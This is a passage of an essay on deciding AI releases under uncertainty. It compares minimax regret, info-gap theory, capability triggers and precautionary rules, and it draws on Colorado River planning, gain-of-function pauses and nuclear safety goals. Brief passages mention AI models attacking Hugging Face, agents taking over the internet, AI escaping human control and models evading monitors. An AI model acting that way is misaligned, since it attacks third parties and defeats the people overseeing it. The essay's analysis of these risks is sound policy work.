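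The Bureau's preferred plan fails in more futures than the maximum flexibility plan, in return for smaller cuts on average. Maximum flexibility protects the reservoirs best, but it could cut deliveries by up to 4 million acre-feet a year. The preferred plan is a ten-year adaptive framework, with new operating rules about every two years and consultations on further action if forecasts put either lake below a set level. Western Water reports that the first rules cut Arizona's supply by 760,000 acre-feet, California's by 440,000 and Nevada's by 50,000.

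The seven states that share the river had not agreed on long-term rules after four years of talks. The simulations could show them when each plan would fail, but the states still had to decide for themselves who should give up water to prevent it.

### Regret and a staged release

Suppose the company in the invented example has a third option besides releasing or withholding its model, a staged release to a limited group of customers. It would bring 0.6 units of benefit instead of 1, but a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm instead of 1,000. The table gives the expected value of each option at three probabilities of catastrophe, with the regret in brackets.

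| Probability of catastrophe | Full release | Staged release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 (0) | 0.599 (0.391) | 0 (0.99) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 (0.5) | 0.5 (0) | 0 (0.5) |
| 1 in 100 | −9 (9) | −0.4 (0.4) | 0 (0) |
| Largest regret | 9 | 0.4 | 0.99 |

Minimax regret selects the staged release because its largest regret, 0.4, is the lowest of any option. Maximin selects withholding, the only option with no possible loss. The results differ because regret also counts the benefit a company gives up by being too cautious.

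By this calculation, a full release is best if the probability is below 1 in 2,250, withholding is best if it is above about 1 in 167, and staging is best in between. The experts therefore only need to settle which of these ranges the probability falls in. Two experts who put the risk at 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200 disagree tenfold, but both should recommend staging.

Minimax regret still depends on the ends of the range. If the most pessimistic expert put the probability above about 1 in 63, the maximum regret from staging would exceed that from withholding, and the rule would switch to withholding.

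Adding an option can also change the choice, even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the company could invest in defences that would be worth 1 unit if the pessimistic expert is right, nothing if the risk is 1 in 1,000, and −1 unit if the optimist is right. The largest regret of staging rises to 1.4, because the company would have done better to invest. The largest regret of withholding rises only to 1, and investing has a largest regret of 1.99. Minimax regret now picks withholding, although the company has learned nothing new about the model. Anyone who applies the rule to AI therefore has to settle the list of options before seeing the results, or a developer could change the choice by adding an option.

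### Information-gap theory

Information-gap theory, founded by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best guess and measures how wrong the guess could be before each policy stopped being good enough. The preferred policy is the one that tolerates the largest error. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend this aim under the name "robust satisficing". To satisfice is to settle for a satisfactory result instead of seeking the best one. They argue that people who try to maximise expected value under severe uncertainty may be deceiving themselves.

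Suppose the company in the example has a best guess of 1 in 10,000 for the probability and wants an expected value of at least 0.5 units. A full release meets this target until the probability reaches 1 in 2,000, five times the guess. A staged release meets it until 1 in 1,000, ten times the guess, so staging is more robust. This comparison doesn't require an upper bound on the probability, which is an advantage when experts cannot agree on one.

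The answer depends heavily on the target. If the company wants at least 0.8 units, only a full release can deliver that, so a full release is the choice under the theory. If the company only wants to avoid an expected loss, withholding achieves this at any probability. A company could justify any of its three options by choosing a suitable target.

Moshe Sniedovich raised a different objection in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010). The theory searches outward from the guess and stops at the first failure, so it measures robustness only near the guess. Under severe uncertainty the guess is likely to be poor, and the truth may lie far outside the area searched. Sniedovich also showed that the theory is a simple case of maximin, since it evaluates each policy by its worst case within that area.

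In an example with ten futures, ordered by their distance from the guess, policy A fails only in the fourth, while policy B succeeds in the nearest four and fails in the rest. Information-gap theory ranks B higher because its first failure is farther from the guess, although A succeeds in nine futures and B in only four. This cannot happen in the release example, where a higher probability always makes a release worse, but it can happen when several uncertain factors interact, as they would in a realistic model of AI risk. Robust decision-making handles this problem better because it tests policies across the whole set of futures.

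### Do the probabilities come back?

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines robust satisficing as RAND's analysts use it and asks whether the rule implicitly relies on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. Ranking policies by the number of futures in which they succeed seems to treat each future as equally likely.

The release example shows how this can happen. Suppose analysts simulate 1,000 futures, each with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and count how often each option avoids an expected loss. If they space the probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale, a full release succeeds in 67 per cent of futures and a staged release in 93 per cent. On an ordinary scale, the figures fall to 10 and 60 per cent. The choice of scale changes these results, just as it changed the average of the experts' range. But a staged release does better than a full release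 on both scales, so that ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

The Colorado figures depend on a similar choice. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the Bureau took 200 of its futures from recent flows, climate models and a scenario of continued drying. After the Bureau had removed 996 unusually wet futures from one of the sources, an algorithm added 200 more that differed as much as possible from the first 200 and from each other. Choosing futures this way is good for exposing weaknesses in a plan, but it means a plan that succeeds in 58 per cent of them does not have a 58 per cent chance of success.

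The Bureau also returned to probability when it judged its results. The method had reduced the question to whether flows would average less than about 10 million acre-feet a year, but the Bureau still had to judge how likely that was. It called the preferred plan "reasonably unlikely" to fail within ten years, because the river had never been dry enough for long enough to cause a failure. It then noted that 2017 to 2026 would probably set a new record low, at about 11.5 million acre-feet a year.

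Mogensen and Thorstad also asked why anyone should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the best policy and counting robustness as one of its merits. They considered reasons from decision theory and voting theory, and used them to choose among versions of the rule. The voting analogy treats each future as a voter who approves every policy that is satisfactory in that future. This is attractive because one extreme future cannot determine the choice, whereas under maximin it can.

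For catastrophes, that attraction is also a weakness, because a simple count treats a policy that narrowly misses its target the same as one that kills millions of people. In the example, both releases have an expected loss at a probability of 1 in 100, but the full release loses 9 units and the staged release loses 0.4. Analysts who use the method on AI should therefore report the size of the failures as well as their number.

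### Capability thresholds as triggers

A capability threshold works like a trigger in an adaptive plan. The signpost is the model's result on a test, the trigger is the result at which the company must act, and the action is a safeguard such as stronger monitoring or a restricted release. The company needs a margin between the trigger and the point of danger, because safeguards take time to build.

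This arrangement can help people who disagree about the odds. The optimistic and pessimistic experts may never agree on the probability of an engineered pandemic, but they might still agree that a model able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen should not be available without strong safeguards. If the optimist is right and no such model appears soon, the agreement imposes little burden.

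AI companies have adopted triggers, but the best-documented uses of the full method are still in fields such as water planning. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that even established techniques for managing risk and analysing hazards were used comparatively little in frontier AI. The Colorado planners had a detailed model of the river's dams and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI affects society.

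Analysts could begin with narrower models, such as SaferAI's ransomware model, which multiplies four factors. Ten values for each factor would give 10,000 combinations. Analysts could test several safeguards against all of them and report where each one fails to keep the damage below a chosen level. They would not need to decide which expert's estimate of the number of gangs was right. The exercise would still leave out attacks that nobody had modelled.

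### The risk limit behind the line

Whoever sets a capability threshold has to decide how much risk to tolerate below it, even though the threshold itself includes no probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues propose making that decision explicit. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and use the model to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold. The same model would help to identify safeguards that bring the risk back down.

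Suppose ten groups a year try to use an AI model to cause a pandemic, and their chance of success depends on the model's score on a test of laboratory skills. These invented figures show the yearly risk with ten groups and with 100.

| Model's test score | Chance of success per group | Yearly risk, 10 groups | Yearly risk, 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
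| 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year puts the capability threshold at a score of 60 per cent if there are ten groups, and 40 per cent if there are 100. A safeguard that stops nine groups in ten would raise either threshold by 20 points. A company that announced only a threshold of 60 per cent would also be accepting some level of risk, but outsiders could not tell what it was.

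In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. They warned that this could make thresholds too strict, for example where criminals have no access to the model, or too lax where many people would try to misuse it. A common risk limit would help a company set consistent thresholds for different dangers, so that it did not accept a hundred times as many expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.

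The proposal still depends on the unreliable estimates that made capability thresholds attractive. A tenfold error in the number of groups moves the line by 20 points. Partly for this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

Even so, it is better to estimate risk when setting a capability trigger than when deciding on a release. A trigger set early applies to models that do not yet exist, so the company is not judging the risk of a product it is ready to sell. Outsiders can then rerun the test to see whether a model has reached the trigger, and they can criticise the reasons for setting it at that level. They can assess those reasons only if the company publishes its risk limit and its model of how harm would occur.

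### Saturated tests and rapid progress

An adaptive plan fails if its signposts stop giving information. Planners can measure a reservoir's level however low it gets, but an AI test cannot show further progress once models reach its maximum score. This happened to most of Anthropic's tests of automated research, so the company fell back on a survey of 16 employees.

Test scores can also jump from one extreme to the other without warning. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, the success rate jumped from zero to 100 per cent with OpenAI's newer models. A trigger set at 50 per cent would have gone from unmet to far exceeded in a single step. Testers therefore need tasks at many levels of difficulty, including some well beyond the abilities of current models.

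A company can deal with saturation by triggering safeguards whenever it lacks evidence that a model is below the threshold, as Anthropic's older policy did. Harmless models will sometimes set off expensive safeguards, but this gives the company a useful incentive to build better tests.

The faster models improve, the further below the dangerous level a company has to set its trigger. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the company tests its models every three months, and the safeguards take six months to build. The trigger then has to allow for nine months of progress. The company should act at about 18 hours if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, and at about 11 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months.

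These doubling times are the UK institute's earlier and later estimates, so a company that had set its trigger at 18 hours would have started work on the safeguards too late. Triggers for AI therefore need a margin based on the fastest plausible progress, and companies need to build some safeguards before any test shows they are needed. Slower development would also leave more time to respond.

### Harm that cannot be undone

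Adaptive plans work best when early failures are small enough to learn from. If Lake Powell falls faster than expected, the Bureau can release more water from reservoirs upstream or cut deliveries. But a company that has published a model's weights cannot take back the copies, and a catastrophe could come without a smaller accident first.

The case for a staged release depends on the company being able to keep the model within its stage. If the weights leaked, a catastrophe might cause the full loss of 1,000 units instead of 100. If the chance of a leak is *q*, the expected loss from a catastrophe is 100 + 900*q*, and the largest regret of staging rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 9*q*. Withholding has a largest regret of 0.99, so it becomes the minimax-regret choice once *q* exceeds about 6.6 per cent. The decision can therefore depend as much on security as on the model's abilities.

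A first stage without a catastrophe also provides little evidence about rare disasters. If a company thought the optimistic and pessimistic experts equally likely to be right, such a stage would raise its confidence in the optimist only from 50 to about 50.3 per cent, because even the pessimist gave the stage a 99 per cent chance of going well. The company would learn much more by looking for events that the two experts predict at very different rates, such as users getting past safeguards or the model evading its monitors.

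In some futures, every plan on the list also fails. In the driest group of Colorado River futures, with average flows below 10 million acre-feet a year, Lake Mead was below 975 feet in about half of all months even under the preferred plan, which relied on large cuts. A developer could similarly find that no available safeguard is enough for a model it has already trained. Its plan should state in advance what it will do in that case, because a trigger that only calls for more safeguards doesn't cover it.

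## Precautionary rules for catastrophic risk

If no available safeguard is enough, a developer has to decide whether to stop, perhaps before anyone knows how likely a catastrophe is. Precautionary rules are meant for such decisions, and they require or permit protective action before anyone has established the probability of harm. Most of them still need some judgement of probability, though often a much rougher one than a numerical risk threshold needs.

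### Three rules under one name

The term "precautionary principle" refers to at least three rules. The mildest, from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, applies when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

A stricter rule shifts the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of a potentially harmful activity. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on this rule at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that the proponent need only prove safety up to some standard, not absolute safety.

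The strictest rule is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. In the invented example, where experts put the probability of catastrophe anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, maximin forbids the release whichever expert is right. The Rio rule only prevents the company from citing the experts' disagreement as a reason not to buy a cheap safeguard. Under a reversed burden of proof, the company must withhold the model until it has shown that the risk is low enough, which requires someone to define how low the risk must be.

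A reversed burden of proof therefore complements a risk threshold but cannot replace it. It determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it would be here with a limit of 1 in 1,000. It also affects how much evidence there is, because a company that is allowed to sell its product until someone proves harm has a reason not to look for it.

For years, a lack of proof that asbestos caused lung disease served as a reason not to regulate it. This history suggests that the Rio rule matters, although critics call it trivial on the grounds that nobody demands absolute proof before acting. In AI, Meta says that evaluators cannot yet definitively quantify a model's risk. That may be a good reason to avoid publishing a number, but under the Rio rule it would be no reason to delay safeguards.

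### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Maximin would be absurd as a rule for everyday life. The philosopher John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, thought it suited only special conditions. Stephen Gardiner applied those conditions to public policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006).

Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. With option A, you either receive $100 or are shot. With option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each result is, option B is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner considers maximin reasonable when nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little for gains above the minimum it guarantees, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

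Frontier AI only partly fits the condition about probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) distinguishes pure Knightian uncertainty from "bounded uncertainty", in which people can put limits on a probability but cannot say where it lies between them. The experts in the example and most real forecasters of AI risk have bounded uncertainty.

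Human extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome. Maximin would be hard to defend for an accident that killed 50 people, the severity threshold in California's law, because societies accept many activities that occasionally kill that many.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who expects this cares a great deal about the gains, but the condition concerns only what a particular precaution would give up. A permanent ban would sacrifice the cures, while a two-month delay would only postpone them. Jones's economic model suggests another way to meet the condition, because wellbeing has a ceiling at higher levels of risk aversion.

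Some philosophers question the whole approach. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's rule does not match people's intuitions about the main environmental cases, and that a varied set of practices from navigation matches them better.

### How realistic is realistic enough?

Any precautionary rule needs a minimum plausibility threshold for the harms it covers. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström estimates that crossing a street has a greater than 1 in 10³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A rule against any action that could conceivably cause a catastrophe would therefore forbid crossing the street. According to Hopster, scholars who disagree about almost everything else in this debate agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm.

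Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has assigned it a probability of sorts. The ethicist David Resnik replies that plausibility is different from probability. He considers a threat plausible if scientific arguments support it, for example because something similar has happened before, even if people think it almost certainly won't happen.

Resnik's distinction still depends partly on probability, because a threat with a sound scientific mechanism could be as unlikely as the one from crossing the street. But judging that a catastrophe is a real possibility takes far less knowledge than judging whether its probability is above 1 in 10,000. The optimistic and pessimistic experts in the example could agree that the danger is real and still disagree about whether its probability is above that limit.

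### Harsanyi's objection and Sunstein's reply

In 1975, the economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin with the example of a New Yorker who has two job offers. One is dull and badly paid but close to home. The other is interesting and well paid but in Chicago, and the plane there might crash. Since dying is the worst outcome, maximin requires the New Yorker to take the dull job. Economists have objected that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would choose this way.

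Sunstein replies that the objection to maximin assumes people have probabilities to work with. The New Yorker deciding whether to fly has them, because airlines have long safety records, so the flight doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions for using maximin. This is a good defence of maximin under pure uncertainty, but Sunstein thinks such cases are rare and concedes that the objection can succeed when uncertainty is bounded. In those cases, maximin can forbid a release that every expert expects to do more good than harm, while the milder worst-case rule for sets of probabilities would allow it.

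*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, although attractive under certain conditions. Sunstein's later paper recommends a rough comparison of outcomes before using it. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and the safer option does not bring very large losses. Regulators can often judge these magnitudes without probabilities. If a technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, maximin would require a ban, but a regulator who can easily bear the loss should not impose one.

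Sunstein also warns against applying maximin to every danger with unknown odds. A society that paid to eliminate 1,000 such dangers might have no money left for a disaster with a 90 per cent chance of happening. He observes that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which earlier writers used as model cases for maximin, now look badly out of date. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a possible catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible case.

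### When stopping is also dangerous

Precaution can justify opposite actions at once. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein objected that a universal precautionary rule would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all". Stopping AI development is also risky, because people might die of diseases that AI would have cured, or a less careful developer might build the dangerous system instead.

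Defenders of precaution reply that it applies only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel turned this reply into a test, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A precautionary rule must specify a harm, the evidence needed to act, and a precaution, and these must be in proportion. Steel divides proportionality into *consistency* and *efficiency*. A rule is consistent if it does not also recommend against its own precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome precaution that the rule can consistently recommend.

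A rule that a company must avoid any action that could conceivably lead to human extinction is inconsistent. It forbids continuing to develop AI, but it also forbids stopping alone, since a careless rival could then take the lead and cause extinction. Steel proposes requiring more evidence of danger before the rule applies, using the least demanding standard at which the rule no longer contradicts itself. A joint halt by all developers would satisfy the rule more easily than a halt by one, because it removes the danger from rivals.

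Maximin has a similar problem. If a rival could cause human extinction even if the company stops, the worst outcome is the same either way, so maximin gives the company no reason to stop alone.

A precautionary rule can still require probabilities when delaying AI would also delay cures. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in about 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,300. Decision-makers would need to judge whether the reduction was larger than that, even if they didn't know its exact size.

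### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US government faced a similar choice over virus research. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin created versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of these "gain-of-function" experiments hoped they would help scientists recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic.

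In May 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated that if ten American high-security laboratories experimented on novel potential pandemic pathogens for ten years, there would be nearly a 20 per cent chance of at least one accidental infection. They put the chance of such an infection spreading widely at 10 per cent or more, which makes the overall chance about 2 per cent or more.

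That summer, federal laboratories reported several safety lapses with anthrax and bird flu. In October the government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It set no limit on the probability of a pandemic, and the gap between rival estimates soon widened to a factor of at least 3 million. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the risk at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year of work in one laboratory. Fouchier, who accounted for extra protections such as vaccinating staff, answered that work like his would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

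The National Institutes of Health commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and Gryphon completed its report in 2016. Because data on human error in laboratories were poor, Gryphon mostly compared the risks of modified viruses with those of natural ones instead of estimating absolute probabilities.

The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of proposals to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Reviewers had to judge, without a numerical limit, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

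The pause changed what laboratories did, even though three years and a large assessment did not produce a probability that both sides accepted. Officials could decide which experiments it covered because it named particular viruses and properties, much as a capability threshold names abilities. The government also paid for much of the research and could stop it by withholding money. It lacks that advantage with frontier AI, most of which private companies fund.

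### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress in AI. He was worried that AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement) and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents with similar flaws but greater abilities could take over the entire internet. He believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

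Dario Amodei proposed a law in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for it, including independent testing and "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is also trying a shorter wait on its own. According to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable.

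A company can follow this rule without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It only has to know when training ended and what the model has done since. Amodei also wants evaluators with employee-level access inside each company, and they could check both. The main ambiguity is which models count as much more capable.

Choosing the length of the wait is harder. If a wait in the invented example forgoes 0.05 units of benefit, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 20,000. The optimistic expert puts the entire risk at 1 in 100,000, so no wait could lower it by that much. The pessimistic expert would support the wait if it removed more than 0.5% of the risk.

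Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He also claims that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Calling the risks "very small" is also a judgement of probability, even without a number.

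*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. This would shift the burden of proof to developers, so it would require a standard of proof, such as a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

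### Does ignorance call for stopping?

Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He thinks the driver needs to stop, but that Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to about 50 km/h and the 14-day trial is more like slowing to 85. If AI is six generations away from escaping human control, six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days.

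Häggström (2025) argues that ignorance about the risk strengthens the case for restraint. In his example, a taxi driver offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. AI developers have no reliable estimate of the risk, are endangering far more people and have not asked most of them. He concludes that developers have an even greater duty of restraint than the driver, and that they should have to show that the risk is small before deploying a model.

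This is a good argument for making developers bear the burden of proof, but ignorance alone does not show that they should stop. The driver in the fog knows that the Grand Canyon is close, and would have no reason to fear a cliff in equally thick fog on the plains of Kansas. Stopping may also be dangerous if other cars are close behind, which is roughly Amodei's worry about rival countries.

Häggström puts the current risk of human extinction from AI in the double-digit percentages. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as estimating about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. If the probability of catastrophe in the invented example were even 10 per cent, the expected loss would be 100 times the benefit, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would rule out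 the release without any precautionary rule. The argument from ignorance matters most to people who do not trust such high estimates.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics distrust the people proposing the rules. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large AI companies could absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public.

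This objection does not depend on the probability of catastrophe, because it concerns who writes the rules and who pays for them. It is stronger against compulsory audits than against the waiting period. Audits could cost a small company almost as much as a large one, while the waiting period would apply only to frontier models and would mostly restrict the leading companies. An independent agency could also set the length of the wait, so that companies could not choose one that suited them. But if a rule both protected the public and shielded the largest companies from competition, lawmakers would have to weigh the safety gained against the competition lost, which requires at least a rough idea of how large the danger is.

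The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen reported that by 2 December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

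## Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

People most often cite nuclear power and aviation as models for numerical limits on AI risk. Regulators in both industries can shut a plant or ground an aircraft, and have worked with accident probabilities for decades. But they seldom decide a case by comparing one estimate with one limit. American nuclear regulators use numerical limits mainly to judge their own rules, and British nuclear regulators use them mainly to decide how hard to press for improvements. Aircraft engineers use them to work out how much backup a system needs.

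### How engineers calculate core damage

The central number in nuclear safety is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of times per year that a reactor will overheat badly enough to damage its fuel. Engineers calculate it with two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

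Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years, and each of its two diesel generators fails to start 1 time in 50. If neither starts, there is a 1 in 10 chance that power will not return before the fuel overheats. If the generators fail independently, both fail 1 time in 2,500, and this sequence damages the core about once in 500,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage to get the total.

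Generators can also fail together, for example because of a flood or contaminated fuel. If a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 430, and the sequence damages the core about once in 86,000 years. A wrong estimate of how often these *common-cause failures* happen can therefore make the calculated risk far too low or too high, even with years of good data on single generators.

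### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission began the first full calculation of this kind in 1972, under the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. Stephen Hanauer, a commission official, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's history *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to the press release, someone living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

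After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. They found that data were often inadequate and that nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures, and they doubted that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed.

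A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama illustrated the study's errors in both directions. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables, which disabled many safety systems at once. The operators then improvised a way to cool the reactor, and the study had given no credit for such improvisation. The nuclear industry thought the errors mostly made reactors look too dangerous. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had at worst understated the risk by a factor of less than four, and had most likely overstated it.

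In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Its staff could still use the method to compare designs and to rank possible accidents by importance if they had suitable data.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve stuck open, coolant escaped, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although the containment building kept in nearly all the radiation. The Reactor Safety Study had correctly identified small leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important sources of risk, even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's priorities did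 not adequately reflect these findings.

### The American safety goals

A presidential commission on the accident urged the NRC to explain its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC's advisers had already recommended numerical goals, and in 1980 they proposed an upper limit and a lower goal for each risk. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces how these proposals became the 1986 policy, which has goals but no upper limits. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. These goals equal annual risks of about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000.

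Engineers find it easier to analyse a reactor than to predict deaths around it, so the NRC later adopted two working targets for the reactor itself. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years per reactor, and a large release of radiation before people nearby can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 years. The second target is consistent with the goal for prompt deaths, 1 in 2 million per year, if a given person nearby would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying from such a release (1/100,000 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000).

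In 1990 the NRC called 1 in 10,000 a "very useful subsidiary benchmark", but considered the calculations too uncertain for such targets to serve as licensing standards. To get a licence, a plant must comply with detailed regulations, and the NRC uses the goals to help judge whether those regulations are strict enough. It later told its staff to make clear that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similarly indirect role for risk thresholds in AI.

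The targets do affect decisions. Under guidance drafted in 1997, the NRC expects plants with an estimated core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000 to propose only changes that do not raise it. When the NRC considers requiring a new safety feature at existing plants, its staff estimate how much the feature would reduce core damage before they weigh the cost.

The 1986 policy also suggested that a "large release" of radiation should happen less than once in a million years, but did not define "large". The staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The commission then let them stop.

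The goals also cover only deaths. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan killed few people, if any, through radiation, but forced more than 100,000 to leave their homes. The NRC considered adding a goal for contaminated land both before and after Fukushima, and decided against it. An AI limit that counted only deaths would similarly leave out an attack that shut down a country's banks.

### Predicted and observed accidents

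Reactors have run long enough for a rough comparison with the target of 1 in 10,000, but the result depends on what counts as one event. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least that many events if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and all events were independent.

| What counts | Events | Reactor-years (approx.) | Observed rate | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
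| American power reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 39% |
| Accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 32% |
| Reactors in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5% |
| The same, plus four earlier reactors with partly melted fuel | 9 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 0.02% |

The count is three by accident but five by reactor because one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima. The accident count is better for testing a statistical model that assumes independence, while the reactor count is better for estimating expected damage. The reactor count also shows what a calculation for one reactor at a time can miss.

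The last row adds Fermi 1 near Detroit, Lucens in Switzerland and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France. Defenders of nuclear power object that these were early designs, and that no Western regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's Soviet design. That is a fair reason not to apply the worldwide rate to a modern American plant. But excluding accidents after they happen lowers the observed rate, and enough exclusions can make any prediction look right.

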